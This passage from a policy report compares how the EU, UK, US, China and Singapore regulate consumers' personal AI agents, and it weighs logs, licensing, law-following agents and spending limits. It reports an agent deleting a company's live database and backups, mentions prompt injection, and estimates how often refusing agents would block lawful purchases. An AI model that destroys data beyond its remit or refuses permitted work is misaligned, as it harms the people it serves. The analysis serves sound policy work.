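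Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not help the user who bought cryptocurrency through her agent if that purchase counts as a financial service. It may also be stricter on shops than the Commission intended. An agent with a conflict of interest would always have to ask the user before buying, and a shop's assistant has an interest in selling the shop's own products. William Fry's lawyers suggest that such an assistant could never buy from the shop's catalogue without asking. The proposal would stop shops from forcing customers to use agents, but it would not require shops to admit agents.

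According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a breach of these rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to show that the conduct was unfair. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. If the Commission found a breach, customers who later sued over the same practice would not have to prove it again, which matters when each has lost only a few euros.

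None of this is law yet. Before the Commission published its text, Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) estimated that the act would not be in force before the end of 2028. If that is right, the rules will apply to agents at least two years newer than today's Muse and Dots.

### British regulators

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. According to its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. The business should test the agent, monitor it with regular human checks, fix problems quickly, and tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this could affect their decisions. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out that the guidance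 is not legally binding. However, businesses must still follow the law it explains, and fines for breaking that law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

Most of the guidance is about companies' agents dealing with customers. Its closest example to a personal agent is a deal comparison service that asks for a customer's preferences and recommends the cheapest offers. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with suppliers. An agent that recommends a new internet provider would probably have to meet the same standard. The guidance doesn't specifically address how a user should authorise the agent to sign the contract.

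The FCA's rules bind the financial firms it authorises. It has said that it relies on existing rules for AI, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. These rules clearly cover a bank that offers its customers an agent. They may not cover a technology company whose agent helps someone choose a savings account, unless the agent's work counts as a regulated activity, such as giving investment advice. TLT's *Agentic AI* reports that the CMA, the FCA and the privacy and communications regulators asked for views on agents at the end of 2025. Neither the CMA nor the FCA appears to have published a penalty over a consumer's own agent.

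### NIST and American law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that American companies mostly follow by choice. In January 2026, a centre within NIST asked for information on securing agents. In February, another NIST centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft plan for a project to show how companies can apply existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0, so that a system can distinguish an agent from a human and link its actions to the person who authorised them. The centre also asks how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

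The project covers agents that organisations run on their own systems, where they have more control. It leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", which is what a personal agent is to a shop, though Booth and colleagues say that later work could cover individuals' agents. The result would be a non-binding practice guide. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the plan drew over 600 formal responses. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, the security chief of the cybersecurity company Trellix, called the government's efforts "barely starting". He has an interest in companies taking the threat seriously, but his description seems fair for agents that belong to consumers.

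No federal law specifically on personal agents appears to be in force, and Senator Warner's bill was still a draft in August. Older laws cover some of what agents do. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 bans buyers from getting around purchase limits on ticket websites. The Federal Trade Commission first enforced it in January 2021, against three New York brokers who had used software to buy tickets in bulk. They faced judgments of over $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. A personal agent that opened ten accounts to get its user more tickets could break the same law.

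Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Both laws could apply to an agent's transactions, but neither specifies what a provider must build.

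### China's opinions on agents

China has gone furthest in making policy specifically for agents. Under the Implementation Opinions of 8 May, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are to define which decisions only the user may make, which the agent may make with her authorisation, and which it may make by itself. The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in each category. For the internet bill, the agent might be allowed to read the contract by itself, need the user's authorisation to send a complaint, and have to leave signing up for 24 months to her.

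The government plans to regulate agents according to risk. In sensitive sectors, authorities can require filings, tests and recalls, and decide where companies may use agents. For everyday entertainment and office work, the government relies more on self-assessment and on the platforms that distribute agents. It also wants to explore registers that record who developed an agent, what it can do and which certificates it has. Industry bodies could rate companies and penalise those that push users into buying things.

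The Opinions bind officials more clearly than companies. Much of their text calls for authorities to "explore" or "study" something, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of a drive to spread AI through the economy. They cover consumer products, since the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) named phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples. No penalty under the Opinions appears to be public. Geopolitechs describes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way.

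### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

In January 2026, Singapore's IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit each agent's access before using the agent, make specific people accountable for it, add technical controls, and tell users what it can do. The framework is voluntary, but organisations must still follow Singapore's ordinary laws.

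Singapore's Government Technology Agency has a more technical framework, which is also voluntary. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that controls should depend on what an agent can do instead of which tools it uses. They list "business transactions" as one capability, covering payments, reservations and other commitments to outsiders. An organisation using the framework considers how each capability could fail, whether through agent error, manipulation by an attacker or a tool malfunction. It then chooses controls for each risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could similarly set few requirements for agents that only compare prices and more for agents that make payments.

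### What regulators could require

A log would address the missing evidence. For the $900 lamp, it would contain the user's $25 limit, the price the agent read, the pages it visited and the order it placed. To make tampering detectable, the provider could calculate a hash of each entry together with the previous hash. Changing one entry would then change every later hash, so an inspector with a copy of the latest one could detect the change. The outside body would need to store only the hashes, so the user's emails could stay with the provider until a court or regulator had reason to open them. Even a complete log may not show why the agent acted as it did.

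Governments could also require providers to register, so that regulators know whom to contact, or to hold a licence that regulators can withdraw. The EU already licenses companies that start payments from a customer's bank account. They need €50,000 in initial capital, plus insurance or a similar guarantee. If only agents able to pay or sign contracts required a licence, developers whose agents just read and draft would not need one.

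Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", completely loyal agents that will commit crimes for their users. Punishing the user afterwards may not be enough if he is hard to find or can't pay. They argue that the law could give AI agents duties without making them legal persons with rights. They see the strongest need for law-following agents in government, where officials could otherwise use obedient agents to replace staff who might refuse an illegal order.

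An agent often can't determine whether an act is legal. It may have no evidence that the machine parts it is buying are for a sanctioned manufacturer, and lawyers disagree about many more ordinary questions. Even a very accurate agent would refuse many lawful requests. Suppose agents handle 30 million purchases, of which one in 100,000 is illegal, and refuse 99% of the illegal purchases and 0.1% of the legal ones. They would stop 297 illegal purchases and about 30,000 legal ones. This is a reason to start with clear prohibitions, such as the ban on paying someone on a sanctions list. Refusing a request also intrudes less on users than reporting them to the police, and few people would trust an agent with their email if it might report them.

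Transaction limits don't depend on the agent's judgement. Their value was clear in August 2012, when faulty software at the broker Knight Capital tried to fill 212 orders and sent over 4 million in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. For personal agents, a bank could cap daily spending or delay the first payment to a new payee. British banks can already hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Limits can also cover actions other than payments. In May, an agent deleted a live database and its backups at the software company PocketOS, whose chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run such commands.

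Supervisors can use their own agents as test customers with invented budgets and preferences, which would let a small authority make thousands of test purchases. They can also use software to look for suspicious patterns in real transactions. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the CMA is developing its own detection systems. Supervisors' agents would also be vulnerable to prompt injection.

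| Instrument | Main failure it addresses | Cost to privacy | Cost to competition | Agents run at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs open to inspection | Missing evidence | High, since logs can contain private mail | Secure storage costs small providers relatively more | The user can switch the log off |
| Registration or licensing | Careless or untraceable providers | Low for users | High for licences, low for registration | There may be no company to license |
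| Law-following agents | Illegal orders from a user or hijacker | Low if the agent refuses, high if it reports | Testing favours large developers | The user can choose a model that doesn't refuse |
| Transaction limits | Large or rapid losses | Low | Banks could set tighter limits for rivals' agents | Limits at the bank still apply |
| Supervisors' agents | Steering and breaches nobody reports | Low for test purchases, high for monitoring real ones | Low | Tests cover the standard software, not users' changes |

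Most of these measures don't cover OpenClaw if both the agent and the model run on the user's own computer. If it uses a hosted model, the model's provider can still refuse illegal requests and keep some records. In either case, the agent has to pay through a bank and buy from a shop, and the rules for those businesses apply whatever software the customer uses. A bank often can't tell whether a customer or the customer's agent is making a payment. It would therefore have to apply its limits to everyone or give people a reason to declare their agents, for example by offering a separate card with a lower limit.

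### Whether existing law is enough

The CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision, according to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*. There is a good case for this, because authorities have already penalised companies for automated sales to sanctioned places and ticket brokers for automated purchases, without a law on AI agents. General rules also stay relevant for longer than detailed ones. A law written in January 2026 might have focused on OpenClaw, but by December most people with an agent were probably using something else. The EU's review of its consumer law found that three directives, the newest from 2011, were still relevant. New duties would also cost small providers more, relative to their size, than Meta or OpenAI.

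This argument falls short in the case of the cryptocurrency purchase. The rules failed to protect the user, but the firm followed them, so a regulator would have nobody to penalise. Existing law also can't make up for missing records that nobody was required to keep. The same EU review found gaps and legal uncertainty. Hayum and colleagues warn that, without mature security frameworks, the use of agents will either stall because people are too cautious or grow until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

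Soto wants the government to amend existing rules to specify how they apply to agents. In consumer law, this could be as simple as starting the cancellation period when the user receives notice of the purchase. Businesses would keep the duty they already know, and only the start of the period would change.

Keeping a log would have to be a new duty, which a regulator could limit to agents that can spend money and whose providers have more than, say, a million users. That would cover Muse and spare a volunteer project the expense, but it would miss a small provider that served only criminals, so banks would still have to watch for suspicious payments. The case for full licensing is weaker for now, because it would impose the highest costs on new competitors and no public case has yet involved the laundering it might prevent.
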